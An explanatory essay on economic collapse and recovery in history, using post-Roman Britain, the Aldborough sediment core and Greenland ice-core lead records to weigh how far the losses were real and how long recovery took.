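# Economic collapse and recovery in history: post-Roman Western Europe, other setbacks, and whether progress can be reversed

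## Economic collapse, recovery and progress, and how they are measured

An economic collapse is a large fall, within a few generations, in a society's output, trade, population or political organisation. The example historians have studied most is Western Europe after Roman rule. Between about AD 400 and 700, the region lost much of its long-distance trade, large-scale manufacturing and town life. Some measures took many centuries to return to their Roman level, which Western Europe later far exceeded. Some people conclude from this history that progress is fragile, because a large, rich and partly literate society collapsed and nothing on the same scale replaced it for centuries. Others conclude that progress is robust, because even a fall of that size did not prevent the Industrial Revolution, which began in a former Roman province. Judging between these views requires care about what fell,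 what the evidence is, and what was happening elsewhere at the time.

### The end of the western empire

Rome had conquered most of the lands around the Mediterranean by the reign of Augustus (27 BC to AD 14), and later emperors added little. The empire was at its height in the first and second centuries AD. In the third century, civil war, invasion and epidemic disease nearly broke it up, and the emperors Diocletian and Constantine restored it around AD 300. From 395, separate emperors ruled the eastern and western halves.

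The western government then lost its provinces in about eighty years. Vandals, Alans and Suebi crossed the Rhine in 406, Visigoths sacked Rome in 410, and the Vandals moved on to North Africa in 429, where they took over the grain, olive oil and tax revenue on which the western army depended. In 476 the general Odoacer deposed Romulus Augustulus, whom historians usually count as the last western emperor. By then the office had hardly any power, so the date is more a convenient marker than a turning point. The eastern empire, which historians often call Byzantine, had its capital at Constantinople and survived until 1453. Its survival counts against any theory that blames the fall of the West on something both halves shared, such as Christianity.

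### Four things that can fall separately

Political unity, total output, output per head and technical knowledge can each fall without the others.

China lost its political unity in 771 BC, when northern invaders sacked the Zhou capital, and regained it only in 221 BC. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter points out that these centuries of war between rival states were also the age of Confucius, of the competing philosophies later known as the Hundred Schools, and of many technical and economic advances.

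Total output is everything an economy produces in a year, and output per head is that total divided by the population. Output per head can rise while total output falls. Suppose an epidemic kills half the people of a farming region, the survivors give up the worst land, and the harvest drops by 40 per cent. Total output is then 60 per cent of its old level and population is 50 per cent, so output per head has risen by a fifth and the survivors eat better. Something like this may have happened more than once. Aeon's *The great myth of empire collapse* reports that physical evidence of ordinary people's health does not match the hunger that poets lamented when empires fell.

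Technical knowledge is the hardest of the four to observe. Technological regress is the loss of a technique from a society that once used it, but a technique can drop out of use while people still remember it. A pottery that serves half a province may close because unsafe roads have cut it off from its customers. An archaeologist who finds no large kilns from the next century cannot tell from that alone whether potters had lost the skill or only the market for their goods.

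Archaeologists often use Tainter's narrower definition, under which a society has collapsed when it shows "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Complexity here means the size of a society, the number of its distinct parts and specialised roles, and the arrangements that hold them together. A band of hunter-gatherers has a few dozen distinct social roles, whereas modern European censuses list 10,000 to 20,000 occupations. "Established" means that the society had held its level, or been building towards it, for more than one or two generations. Tainter therefore excludes the Carolingian Empire, the Frankish state of Charlemagne and his heirs, which he considers a failed attempt at empire-building. "Rapid" means within a few decades, and a slower loss counts as weakness or decline. Roman (2023) still starts from this definition in *Theories and Models*.

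The main attraction of Tainter's definition is that it applies to villages as well as empires and avoids the word "civilisation", which he distrusts because scholars tend to award it to societies that resemble their own. But he treats collapse as a political process that often causes economic damage, so he leaves output and population out of the definition. The geographer Jared Diamond includes population. His definition, quoted in ConservationBytes' *What does collapse mean and should we continue using the term* (2022), is a drastic drop in either population or complexity, over a considerable area and for an extended time.

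Defining collapse as simplification also leaves out human welfare. Daniel Steel of the University of British Columbia (UBC), Amanda Giang and Kian Mintz-Woo argue in UBC's *What is societal collapse?* that this definition counts the twentieth-century break-up of the colonial empires as a collapse, though most people would celebrate it. They would reserve the word for a society that loses its collective capacity to meet most people's basic needs, in a way that is hard to reverse. Tainter says that the ends of the British, French and Spanish empires could join his list, with the qualification that government at home continued.

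Tainter's time limit is also a problem when the question is economic. Roman political control in the West ended within about a lifetime, but the western economy contracted between the fifth century and the seventh, at different speeds in different places. Under Tainter's limit, much of that contraction counts only as decline. A limit of a few generations, applied to output and population as well as to government, would count more of it as collapse.

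### Proxies and their faults

Nobody in the Roman world compiled statistics on output, and they are hard to reconstruct. The archaeologist Andrew Wilson (2014), in *Quantifying Roman Economic Performance by Means of Proxies*, thinks it impossible to calculate Roman output per head meaningfully. Historians still disagree over whether the empire had about 55 million people or about 100 million at the end of the first century AD. That alone changes estimates of output per head by a factor of nearly two, and total output also has to be guessed. One graph of incomes since 200 BC assumes that average income before industrialization could not exceed twice subsistence, so it cannot show whether the Romans did better than that.

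Economic historians therefore use proxies, measurable traces such as lead in polar ice or broken pots, in place of the missing figures. An activity leaves a residue, some of which survives, and archaeologists find part of what survives, then publish and date part of what they find. A change in the final count reflects a change in the original activity only if these steps stayed roughly constant over time, and often they did not.

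One reason is that evidence survives unevenly. A sunken cargo of amphorae, the clay jars in which Romans shipped oil and wine, stays visible on the sea bed far longer than a cargo in wooden barrels. As merchants switched to barrels, wrecks became harder to find, whether or not trade had shrunk. Texts survive unevenly too. The medievalist Marc Bloch argued from written references that the water-mill, an ancient invention, became common only in the early Middle Ages. In 1984 Örjan Wikander pointed out that the number of references depends on which genres were in fashion, because saints' lives, law codes and monastic charters mention mills and epic poems mostly do not. When Wilson plotted excavated mills instead, the largest numbers came from the second and third centuries AD, for which no surviving literary source mentions a water-mill.

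Uncertain dating can change the shape of a graph even when nobody disputes the finds. A. J. Parker's catalogue of Mediterranean shipwrecks has 1,189 from before AD 1500, many of which nobody can date closely. Parker counted each wreck at the midpoint of its possible range, so a ship that could have sunk at any time between 150 BC and AD 400 counts as a whole wreck at AD 125. Nearly every other wreck known only to be Roman also falls in the second century, which makes that century look busy. Wilson instead spread each wreck evenly over its range, so that this ship would add about 0.18 of a wreck to each full century. With his method, wrecks drop sharply between the first century and the second. Wilson does not interpret that drop as a fall in trade, because finds on land do not show one. When he tried a longer list of 1,646 wrecks in slices of 20 and 25 years, the peaks moved so much that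 he recommends nothing finer than half-centuries.

The remaining fault is to treat one place or one good as representative of a whole economy. Wilson added up the capacity of the vats in 43 Roman fish-salting factories and found a peak in the late second century AD. When he separated the regions, he found that the factories of Spain, Portugal and North Africa had peaked in the first century. The later peak came from Brittany, where builders put up some very large plants after AD 150. The combined curve alone would have given the wrong date for the Mediterranean boom. Worse, one curve of lead levels that historians have used as a guide to Roman growth came from a single Spanish peat bog, and the timing of its crucial stretch depended on two radiocarbon dates.

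Proxies are still useful. Some conclusions hold despite almost any dispute about sample size. For example, people salted fish in jars before the first century BC and after the sixth century AD, but they built factories with rows of concrete vats only between those dates. Agreement among several proxies also helps, provided that they are independent. Two of the four indicators that the historian Walter Scheidel compared in 2009 used the same shipwrecks, plotted by Parker's method and by Wilson's. More recently, Oddo, Traverso and Verboven (2026) compared lead from Greenland ice with coinage, weather and war in *Economic dynamics of the Early Roman Empire*. Opinion has converged somewhat on the growth that preceded the collapse. According to *Lead pollution and the Roman economy*, most historians accept that the Roman economy grew to some degree through trade and specialisation, while production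 stayed mainly agricultural.

### Recovery, ratchets and the word "irreversible"

Recovery time is the number of years from the start of a decline until a stated measure regains its earlier peak, so it depends heavily on the measure. In Tainter's chronology, Egypt's Old Kingdom fell apart in 2181 BC and a new dynasty began to restore order in 2131, but local rulers kept some independence until about 1870. Political recovery took fifty years if it is dated to the new dynasty's first efforts, or about three centuries if it is dated to the end of local independence. Fish-salting took far longer to recover. Wilson thinks nobody matched the Roman scale of production and trade in salted fish until the early modern period, or perhaps the nineteenth century, though changes in tastes in food may account for some of the delay.

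A permanent loss is a decline after which a society never regains its earlier level, but observers can only establish that it has not recovered yet. By the eleventh or twelfth century AD, the occupied area of southern Mesopotamia, the heartland of the world's oldest cities, had shrunk to about 6 per cent of its extent 500 years earlier. Tainter reports that mainly nomads used the land until modern times. An observer in 1500 would have had good reason to call that loss permanent.

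"Progress" needs similar care. The historian Ada Palmer explains in *On Progress and Historical Change* (2016) that the word makes colleagues wary because of Whig history, the habit of telling the past as a march towards modern liberal government. Such history treats whole periods and continents as dead ends. Palmer still uses the word, since it is hard to know what else to call the eradication of smallpox. It helps to specify what kind of progress is meant. A historian can look for a rise in output per head, or in the stock of working techniques, without judging whether the Middle Ages were good or bad. Palmer traces the picture of a dark age between two bright ones to the Florentine Leonardo Bruni in the 1420s and 1430s, and the hope that every generation might live better than the last to Francis Bacon in the early seventeenth century.

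If progress is irreversible, a society cannot lose its gains, and if collapse is irreversible, it cannot regain what it has lost. Irreversible progress is called a ratchet, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way. Western Europe is a counterexample to both claims as general laws about regions, because it lost a great deal and then got it back.

The fractal claim bears on a separate question, whether either law holds for the world as a whole. A fractal is a shape whose parts resemble the whole at every magnification, and the claim is that rise and fall similarly look alike in a town, a state, a civilisation or the world. In *This Too Shall Pass*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson extends the claim to today's integrated world economy, which he expects to fall as regional civilisations did.

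World output can avoid falling even if every region collapses at some point. Suppose ten regions have equal output, and over a century one loses 80 per cent of its output while the other nine grow by 10 per cent. World output ends at 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 1.01 times its starting level. All ten regions can collapse in turn without the world total ever going down, provided each recovers before the next one falls. But at these rates, the total falls if the collapsing region produces more than a ninth of world output, and if that region produces half, the world loses 35 per cent.

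One society can copy a technique without taking it from another, so a technique disappears from the world only when the last society that practises it stops. Western Europeans could lose a skill that people in Constantinople or Baghdad still had, and learn it again later.

Both mechanisms work only if the parts fail at different times, and Tainter doubted that they still would. The writer Matthew Butterick, in *The collapse of complex societies*, quotes his prediction: "Collapse, if and when it comes again, will this time be global." Rome is weak evidence either way on whether the world could recover from a global collapse, because Western Europe had functioning neighbours to trade with and learn from, and nobody has yet seen a world economy recover without them.

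### Decline or transformation

Historians disagree even about whether Rome fell. Edward Gibbon's *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776–88) set the older pattern, in which a state weakened from within gave way to invaders. From the 1970s, Peter Brown and other scholars of late antiquity, roughly AD 250 to 750, instead described a transformation in which religion, law and learning changed but continued, and the new kings imitated Roman style. Bryan Ward-Perkins replied in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) that western living standards dropped startlingly between the fifth and seventh centuries, most severely in Britain, and that "the end of a civilisation" was a fair name for it. Sean Kingsley's sympathetic review, *The end of the world as they knew it* (2005), also reports Ward-Perkins's suspicion that historians read their own times into the story.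 André Piganiol declared Roman civilisation "assassinated" in 1947, soon after the German occupation of France, and talk of peaceful transformation suits a Europe that no longer favours empires. The suspicion is probably right, but it discredits neither side, and much of the disagreement arises because the two sides study different kinds of evidence. For example, gold coins show Theodoric, the Ostrogothic king who ruled Italy after Odoacer, in a Roman pose with a Latin inscription. They are good evidence that Roman royal style continued, but they don't show how many Italians still had tiled roofs.

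## Britain after Roman rule

The drop that Ward-Perkins describes was steepest in Britain. Rome invaded the island in AD 43 and ruled most of it for over 350 years. In 407 the usurper Constantine III took an army from Britain to the Continent, and by his death in 411 Britain was no longer a working part of the empire. Most of the texts describing the following century were written 200 to 400 years later, so historians depend on excavated objects for nearly everything they know about its economy. Robin Fleming, a historian at Boston College, published a book on those objects in 2021.

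### Coins, pots, buildings and nails

Of Britain's losses after Roman rule, the end of coinage is the easiest to date, because coins carry emperors' names. According to Moorhead and Walton's *Coinage at the End of Roman Britain*, very few bronze coins reached Britain after the mints in Gaul stopped striking them around 395. Silver stopped arriving soon after 402 and gold soon after 408, apart from a trickle. Moorhead and Walton count 28 new gold coins from the whole island for the years 411 to 491. People went on using the old money for a while. They clipped silver from the edges of coins but spared the emperor's head, so a clipped coin probably still passed as money. *Coin use post c.AD 440* puts the last traces of coin use at about 430. After that, people treated coins as metal. The Patching hoard from West Sussex, buried in the later fifth century, contains both coins and 54 pieces of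 scrap silver.

Silver coins became scarce across the whole empire after 402, so the break in supply does not by itself show that the British economy had failed. But it left people without the small change they had used to buy ordinary goods.

The large potteries closed at about the same time. Briscoe, who studies pottery stamps, finds in *The Fifth Century* that most centres were winding down before 400 and that there is very little evidence of anyone firing a kiln after about 410. By about 420 potters had given up even the slow wheel, a simple turntable. These dates are uncertain because archaeologists date late Roman pots by the coins found with them, and nobody knows how long the old coins stayed in use. A pot found beside a coin of 395 might date from 400 or from 430. Lyne (2016), in *The End of Roman Pottery Production in Southern Britain*, argues that potters in the south-east kept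 making some Roman-style wares, on a much smaller scale, into the middle of the fifth century.

Fitzpatrick-Matthews and Fleming think they have identified some of these last potters' work in graves and wells around Baldock, a small Roman town in Hertfordshire, and at other sites across southern England. The pots, which they call "slightly odd", are Roman in style but miniature, lopsided or finished with the wrong coating. At Bestwall Quarry in Dorset, the last potters prepared their clay poorly, fired some of it badly and lined their kilns clumsily. These potters still had kilns and presumably some customers, so the faults in their work are fairly direct evidence that they were losing skill as well as trade.

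Wheel-thrown pottery vanished from western Britain, where Roman influence lasted longest, as well as from the areas settled by Germanic peoples, whom historians call Anglo-Saxons. The settlers' cultural preferences therefore cannot fully explain the loss of the potter's wheel, although Briscoe is tempted to explain it that way.

Builders stopped making brick and tile and stopped laying mortared stone. Fleming explains in Harvard Gazette's *medieval recycling* (2010) that until the eleventh century nearly all the stone in early churches came from Roman ruins, and that masons were still reusing Roman brick and tile in the fourteenth. This loss affected fewer people than the loss of pots did. Most households in Roman Britain had never had the means or the wish to build in stone, according to a 2023 review of Fleming's *The Material Fall of Roman Britain, 300–525 CE*. Fleming (2013) dates the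 end of both urban life and industrial-scale manufacturing to within a generation of the year 400.

Iron also became scarce. *Scavenging Iron from the Ruins of Roman Britain* (2025), a blog's summary of a 2012 article by Fleming, reports that Roman Britain smelted more than 2,200 tons of iron a year in the second and third centuries. One short-lived fort in Scotland held a cache of almost a million nails. Roman smelters left enormous heaps of slag, whereas the few known smelting sites of the fifth and sixth centuries typically yield a few kilograms. Smiths worked scrap instead. At Bath, somebody hacked the lead clamps out of the temple complex before it fell down around 450. According to Fleming's *The ritual recycling of Roman building material* (2018), most copper-alloy and lead objects from lowland Britain in the fifth and early sixth centuries were made of scavenged Roman metal.

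Fleming also thinks that hobnailed boots and nailed coffins disappeared in the last decades of the fourth century. That looks a little early, because some of the Baldock graves with slightly odd pots contain both, and she and Fitzpatrick-Matthews would date those graves to the fifth century.

### Below the level of the Iron Age

In *A Return to Prehistory?*, an extract from his 2005 book, Ward-Perkins argues that Britain's economy fell below its pre-Roman level after Roman rule ended. He compares southern Britain in the fifth and sixth centuries with the same region just before the Roman conquest. He finds four features in the late Iron Age that he cannot reliably find after Roman rule and that reappear only around AD 700.

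| Feature | Before AD 43 | Around AD 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Imported pots | Gaulish pottery, along with wine | Pots from the Continent |
| Pottery industry | Native wares with regional distribution | Wheel-turned pottery made at Ipswich |
| Silver coin | Native silver coinages | New silver coins |
| Coastal trading places | Settlements such as Hengistbury, in modern Dorset | Hamwic (Saxon Southampton) and London |

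On this measure, southern Britain took about three centuries to return to its prehistoric level. Recovery to the Roman level took far longer, though nobody has a good figure. *Scavenging Iron from the Ruins of Roman Britain* guesses that Britain did not match Roman metal output until the late seventeenth century at the earliest.

Ward-Perkins measures complexity, and all four of his features concern exchange and specialised production. They show that people in 500 bought and sold much less than their ancestors had in AD 40, but not whether they ate less or how large the population was.

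Mediterranean pottery did reach western Britain in the fifth and sixth centuries, and some of it has been found at a beach market at Bantham in Devon. *Romano-British Pottery in the Fifth Century* (Gerrard 2016) includes this trade among the subjects of current research. These imports are an exception, but Briscoe judges the quantities far too small to have supplied a region.

Fine craftsmanship also survived for a powerful few. In the early seventh century, mourners at Sutton Hoo in Suffolk buried an East Anglian ruler with Mediterranean silver, Frankish gold coins and superb jewellery from local workshops. Ward-Perkins points to a plain pottery bottle in the same grave. It was wheel-made, so it must have come from abroad, and it was probably a prestigious possession. In Roman Britain a peasant could have owned one like it, and only its rough finish would have been unusual.

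### How a fall can go past the starting point

Ward-Perkins argues that when the Roman economy collapsed, people could not fall back on the economy that had existed before it, because the Roman economy had replaced it. *The Danger of Specialization* (2021) reproduces the long passage from his book that makes this argument.

Large workshops can sell good pots cheaply if they make a great many. To do so they need skilled workers, a transport network, many scattered customers with money to spend, and people to maintain the roads, boats, wagons, inns and coinage. While this system works, households have little reason to make their own pots or buy worse ones from a neighbour. Local potters lose their trade, and after a few generations nobody in the district knows how to make pots. When war or the end of government breaks the network, or customers run out of money, the workshops close. Households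 can then neither buy pots from the workshops nor get them locally, which leaves them with less than their ancestors had before the workshops existed.

When production is concentrated in large centres, a local disruption can cut off supplies elsewhere. Suppose a pottery sells 1,000 pots a year in each of ten districts and must sell 7,000 to cover its costs. If fighting cuts off four districts, the pottery closes, and the other six lose their supply even though their roads are still safe and people there can still pay. Late Roman Britain was exposed to this danger. Esmonde Cleary's review of *The Material Fall of Roman Britain, 300–525 CE* (2022) notes that by the late fourth century much of the industry had gathered into fewer and larger centres, each supplying more than one region.

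Ward-Perkins's argument implies that simple, self-contained economies should have suffered the least damage, and two cases from the south-west fit it rather well. Black Burnished ware began as a local craft of the Dorset Iron Age. According to *Black Burnished Ware and the Fifth Century*, under Roman rule it came to supply many parts of the province on an almost industrial scale, and the army played an important part in distributing it. The industry then ended altogether instead of shrinking back into a local craft. By contrast, Bidwell (2016), in *Fifth Century Pottery in Devon and North East Cornwall*, reports that potters in western Cornwall seem to have gone on making pots from the local clay throughout the fifth century. Roman control had always been weak in that peninsula, and its economy was about as simple and self-contained as any in Roman Britain.

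The loss of skill can explain the depth of the fall in the first generation or two, but the three-century length of the gap has more to do with a missing market. People in Britain were soon shaping pots by hand and firing them in bonfires, which is not hard to relearn, but specialist potters with wheels did not return. Ward-Perkins himself attributes their absence to a lack of customers, though he admits that he finds it "hard to credit" that there were too few to support any specialist.

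Fleming attributes the missing market to the withdrawal of the Roman state. The state had collected taxes in precious metal and in kind, and had moved grain and other supplies from producers to soldiers and officials. Merchants transported pots along the same routes. Landowners, who were often also officials, spent their rents on villas, mosaics and silver plate. When the state withdrew, the taxes, the protected routes and the landowners' spending ended, removing the reason for much specialised work.

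Fleming traces the effects well beyond pots. Roman-period farmers had introduced many new fruits, nuts, vegetables and herbs, which needed orchards, gardens and people who knew how to tend them. Once the buyers had gone, people had little reason to keep up the work, and some of the introduced species vanished from Britain for a thousand years or more. People first made do with old goods, and even took first- and second-century pots from old cemeteries. When these ran out, they made new ones, which were few and crude because of what she calls the "great de-skilling".

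Esmonde Cleary admires the book but thinks it takes the collapse of the Roman system for granted. He objects that Roman government also ended across the Channel and, on the whole, nothing comparable followed, so something must have made Britain different. The same objection applies to Ward-Perkins. If specialisation makes an economy fragile, Italy, which was more specialised than Britain, should have ended up at least as poor. Ward-Perkins replies that the Mediterranean may have fallen just as far, but from a higher starting point, and so ended at a higher level. That is possible, but it would mean that specialisation does not determine how poor an economy ends up. Exchange in Britain seems to have stopped almost completely, while some trade, towns and coinage survived in the western Mediterranean. One likely reason is that economic complexity had arrived in Britain more or less with Roman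 power, as Ward-Perkins observes of the distant northern provinces generally. Around the Mediterranean, it was centuries older than Roman rule and depended less on the Roman state.

The 2023 review raises a different doubt, which is that Fleming followed the materials most typical of Roman life, so she was bound to find a decline when they disappeared, and the result could also be described as a change. The warning about selection is fair, since many rural people had never been deeply involved in the Roman economy, and the fifth century may have been less of a break for them. But cheap pots and iron nails had reached far down the social scale, and people robbed graves for crockery because they lacked it, not merely because their tastes had changed.

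### The Aldborough core

Loveluck, Millett and colleagues (2025) challenged part of this picture in *Aldborough and the metals economy of northern England, c. AD 345–1700*. Aldborough, in North Yorkshire, was the Roman town of Isurium Brigantum, on the edge of one of Europe's largest lead-producing regions. The researchers reconstructed the history of metalworking there from the pollution it left behind.

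Researchers took a core of sediment 5.96 metres long from an abandoned channel of the River Ure, 500 metres from the town. Floods had slowly laid down silt in the channel, and airborne pollution from metalworking had settled on each new surface. The researchers dated the layers by radiocarbon, by pollen, and by luminescence, which estimates how long ago sediment last saw daylight. For the years from about 345 to 1700, they sampled the core in two-centimetre units and measured 56 elements, the important ones being lead, silver, copper, zinc, iron, arsenic and phosphorus. Copper, zinc and silver tend to rise with lead when people smelt galena, the main lead ore. Arsenic and phosphorus rose with iron during the centuries when people smelted iron ore on a large scale.

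Ordinary silt and dust contain lead and iron, so a change in the natural sediment could raise all the metal concentrations at once without any increase in metalworking. To correct for this, Loveluck and colleagues divided the lead, silver and iron values by the amount of titanium, which comes from natural dust. If lead and titanium both double, the ratio stays the same and the increase is probably natural. When the ratio rises, the extra lead probably came from human activity.

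The core's results for the later centuries agree well with written records. Lead pollution rises in the late twelfth century, when Henry II was requisitioning Yorkshire lead for his buildings. It drops suddenly in the 1530s, when metal stripped from the dissolved monasteries flooded the market. Iron falls sharply around the time of the Black Death. The study cites this agreement as grounds for trusting the core in earlier centuries that have no such records.

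Loveluck and colleagues report that lead pollution, already low, dipped slightly between the later fourth century and the mid-fifth, then rose a little until the mid-sixth. Iron pollution also declined slightly in the early to mid-fifth century, then climbed until the mid-sixth. In the second half of the sixth century all the metals fell sharply, and copper, zinc and silver reached their lowest levels of the last 1,500 years. The researchers are unsure why, but suggest plague and other epidemics. Iron recovered in the early seventh century, and in the late ninth and early tenth centuries it was more than double its later medieval level.

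The worst moment at Aldborough came about 150 years after Roman government ended, which is not what the southern evidence would suggest. Antiquity's press release, *Britain's economy did not collapse after the Romans left* (2025), extended the finding from one town to the whole country. Archaeology Magazine's *Britain's Economy Remained Surprisingly Robust After Roman Collapse* reported no apparent drop-off in production. The University of Cambridge announced a "Viking-age industrial boom", which fairly describes the iron but refers to a period more than four centuries after Roman rule ended.

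These headlines overstate the evidence. The analysis begins around 345, when lead pollution was already low, so it leaves out the second and third centuries, the period covered by the figure of 2,200 tons of iron a year. Measurements that start after an industry has shrunk will show little further decline. The paper acknowledges that lead smelting in the fifth and sixth centuries was small in scale. None of Ward-Perkins's four features measures metal output, so a busy ironworks in Yorkshire would not disprove his claim that exchange in southern Britain fell below its Iron Age level.

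The dating is also weak near the peak and the crash. One outlying date, at a depth of 1.02 metres, widens the margin of error for everything between about 345 and 1100. Loveluck and colleagues, whose model places that depth in the early or mid-sixth century, claim confidence only in trends that last several decades. The silt from the mid-fourth century to the early sixth is only about ten centimetres thick, or five of their two-centimetre units, so the fifth-century trend rests on very little sediment. There is also some doubt about the source of the iron. Arsenic begins to follow iron, in the way typical of smelting centres, only in the early sixth century. Before then, some of the iron pollution could have come from smiths reworking old metal, as Fleming's account would predict.

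Even so, the study refutes the strong claim that smelting on any scale, and the skills it required, disappeared when Roman rule ended. Unless the dates are badly wrong, people near Aldborough were producing iron in growing amounts by the early sixth century, without new coinage or an imperial government. Making iron takes organisation as well as skill. As the archaeologist Jane Kershaw explains in Chemistry World's *Metal working didn't collapse after the Romans left Britain*, workers have to mine the ore, smelt it, hammer it and weld it, and others have to manage woodland for charcoal. Loveluck and colleagues propose that "islands" of metal-producing communities survived, and point to a similar community at Vireux in the Ardennes, where ironworking continued from the first century to the sixth and beyond.

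An exception like Aldborough is compatible with a severe decline around it. Most of the evidence for collapse comes from the south and east, where people had relied most on coins and distant workshops, while Aldborough had ore nearby and a long tradition of working it. Similar cores from the Weald and the Forest of Dean, two of the main iron districts of the Roman south, would help show whether Aldborough was typical.

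## Lead and silver production from Rome to the Middle Ages

Greenland ice can show when Roman lead production fell, because its yearly layers go back well before Rome and contain lead from smelters across western Europe. The Aldborough core begins too late to show this.

### From the furnace to the ice

Most ancient silver came from ores that also contained lead, chiefly galena. *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues, wars* (McConnell, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) describes how Roman workers extracted silver at Rio Tinto in south-western Spain. They crushed and roasted the ore, then smelted it for about ten hours at roughly 1,200°C in small clay furnaces. They added more lead to collect the silver and ran off the mixture. They then separated the two metals by cupellation, heating the alloy in air until the lead oxidised and left the silver behind.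 Most of the pollution escaped during smelting. Lead particles clung to dust, and winds carried a small share of them to the Arctic, where they fell with the snow.

Economic historians value this residue because silver was a large part of Roman money, so the amount people mined should bear some relation to the amount of business they did. Unlike shipwrecks and potsherds, which archaeologists have to find, the ice has a layer even for a year with no smelting, with little lead in it.

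Until 2018, the commonly used graph of lead in Greenland ice was based on 18 samples, each covering two years of snow, for the nineteen centuries from 1100 BC to AD 800. Lead appeared to peak in the first century BC, which suggested that the economy had not grown under the emperors.

McConnell and colleagues melted about 420 metres of ice core in a continuous stream and measured its lead more than 21,000 times, which gave them about twelve distinct readings for each Roman year. They dated the ice to within a year or two by counting annual layers. To isolate the lead from smelting, they subtracted the lead from natural dust and volcanoes. They used cerium to estimate the dust's share, much as the Aldborough team used titanium, and assumed a constant amount for volcanoes.

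To estimate emissions from fallout, the researchers ran a computer model of the atmosphere backwards from the drilling site. Nobody has weather data for the Roman period, so they used the weather of 1920 to 1999. In the model, a smelter in southern Spain that emits one kilogram of lead per second, or about 31,500 tonnes a year, deposits 12.9 micrograms a year on each square metre of the site. Fallout of half a microgram per square metre a year therefore implies emissions of about 1,200 tonnes a year. Lead from China would have reached Greenland far less efficiently, so they treat the record as a measure of European emissions.

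### The break in the 160s

The new record shows more lead pollution under the Empire than under the Republic, reversing the earlier ranking. Lead was very low during the civil wars of the first century BC, rose quickly from 17 BC and stayed high until the 160s AD. McConnell and colleagues estimate that emissions averaged 1,100 tonnes a year in the first century AD, with single years ranging from 300 to 3,800. That average was nearly four times the level of the Republic's last decades, which implies about 300 tonnes a year in that period.

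The high level ended with the Antonine plague, an epidemic, probably of smallpox, that recurred in the empire from 165 until about 193. Lead fell further in the third century, reaching its lowest level since 900 BC during the civil wars and epidemic of 235 to 284. The first major recovery came only around 750. *Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives* (Delile, Dendievel and colleagues, 2026) puts the drop in Greenland lead between the early and late Roman periods at about a factor of three. On the 2018 estimate, that is a fall from 1,100 tonnes a year to a little under 400.

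The ratios are more reliable than the tonnages. *Pan-European atmospheric lead pollution, enhanced blood lead levels, and cognitive decline* (McConnell, Chellman and colleagues, 2025), by much the same team, used three ice cores and a newer version of the model. It put the imperial peak at about 4,200 tonnes a year if all the lead came from Rio Tinto, or 3,000 if it came equally from all known Roman mines. Both figures fall outside the 2018 study's margin of error, a factor of two, but the timing of the rise and fall did not change.

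Lead production fell about 240 years before the Vandals crossed the Rhine and 310 years before Odoacer deposed the last western emperor, so the end of Roman rule cannot have caused the fall. This timing is hard to reconcile with any account of the decline that starts with the barbarian invasions. The loss of so much mining did not bring down the government either, since Diocletian and Constantine rebuilt the empire while lead production was still low. If lead production tracks the whole economy, the West had lost much of its prosperity long before the fifth century, which was a late stage of the decline. But if the fourth-century economy was healthy, lead production is a poor guide to it.

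The plague is an obvious possible cause of the decline, since it killed miners, drove others to flee, and left fewer people to buy metal. In their 2025 paper, McConnell and colleagues cite an estimate of 5 to 10 million deaths, or roughly a tenth of the population. But the historian Richard Saller doubts that the lead figures can support this argument. In *Proxies for Economic Performance in the Roman Empire* (2022), he concludes that careful statistical analysis does not support the plague as the shock that halted Roman growth.

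Disease also does not easily explain the length of the slump. The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's people from 1348, and Arctic lead dropped by half or more. Yet by the later fifteenth century lead was rising again even in the Russian Arctic, where it had stayed low the longest. An epidemic that killed a much smaller share of the population may have started the Roman decline, but something else must have kept production low for more than five centuries. McConnell and colleagues suggest that Roman society was less resilient, but they do not explain why.

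### Melle and the medieval recovery

The same group focused on the years after 500 in McConnell, Chellman and colleagues (2019), *Pervasive Arctic lead pollution suggests substantial growth in medieval silver production*, using twelve cores from Greenland and one from Severnaya Zemlya in the Russian Arctic. In northern Greenland, lead pollution nearly tripled between 500 and 1000, growing by an average of 0.2 per cent a year. Most of the sustained growth came after about 625.

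The increase was far from steady. Between about 740 and 785, lead rose four- to sixfold from a low point. The most likely source is Melle, in western France, where miners had worked silver-bearing lead ore since 602. A mint opened there in 751 and later struck coins for Charlemagne. Mines around Wirksworth in Derbyshire contributed from about 780.

The researchers could narrow down the source because Greenland and Severnaya Zemlya, in the Russian Arctic, receive different mixtures of European air. Lead from Germany and eastern Europe has a higher ratio of fallout on Severnaya Zemlya to fallout on Greenland than lead from France or England does. Between 770 and 815 this ratio was about the same as at the height of the Roman Empire, so the lead probably came from former Roman territory. The method cannot distinguish Melle from Wirksworth because their ratios are too similar.

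For those 45 years, Arctic lead stood above its level at the height of the empire. It fell sharply after Charlemagne's death in 814 and did not stay at or above the Roman level for decades at a time until the twelfth century. Counting from the 160s, the first brief recovery therefore took about 600 years, and a lasting one took between 930 and 1,040 years.

Even the longer figure may be too short. McConnell and colleagues warn that medieval mines lay farther north than Roman ones, and that smoke from farther north reaches the Arctic more easily. The Arctic could therefore have received as much lead in the twelfth century as in Roman times, even though Europe was producing less than Rome had.

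Much of the medieval record also reflects mining in a few districts. Miners opened rich deposits at Rammelsberg, in the Harz Mountains of Germany, in 968. Famine and disease emptied those mines between 1002 and 1016, the workings flooded, and lead in the Russian core dropped at once. It dropped again between 1203 and 1206, when Otto the Welf, one of two rivals for the German crown, destroyed the smelters around Goslar. These matches are good evidence that the dating is right. They also show how much a single mining district could affect the whole series, so it may not be a reliable history of the European economy.

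### The evidence from peat

Peat bogs also collect lead from the air, and many lie much closer to the mines. Delile and colleagues used 19 peat records to trace the lead's sources. Lead has four stable isotopes, and decaying uranium and thorium add to three of them, so their proportions depend on the age and history of the rock. Smelting leaves those proportions almost unchanged. The researchers compared the lead in each peat sample with a database of about 7,000 analyses of ore from Europe and the Mediterranean, and counted the statistically significant matches. Their index is the average number of matches per sample in each period.

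| Period | Dates | Matches per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Iron Age | 800–50 BC | 51 |
| Early Roman | 50 BC–AD 250 | 122 |
| Late Roman | 250–500 | 63 |
| Early Middle Ages | 500–1000 | 42 |
| High Middle Ages | 1000–1300 | 91 |
| Late Middle Ages | 1300–1500 | 130 |
| Contemporary | after 1950 | 28 |

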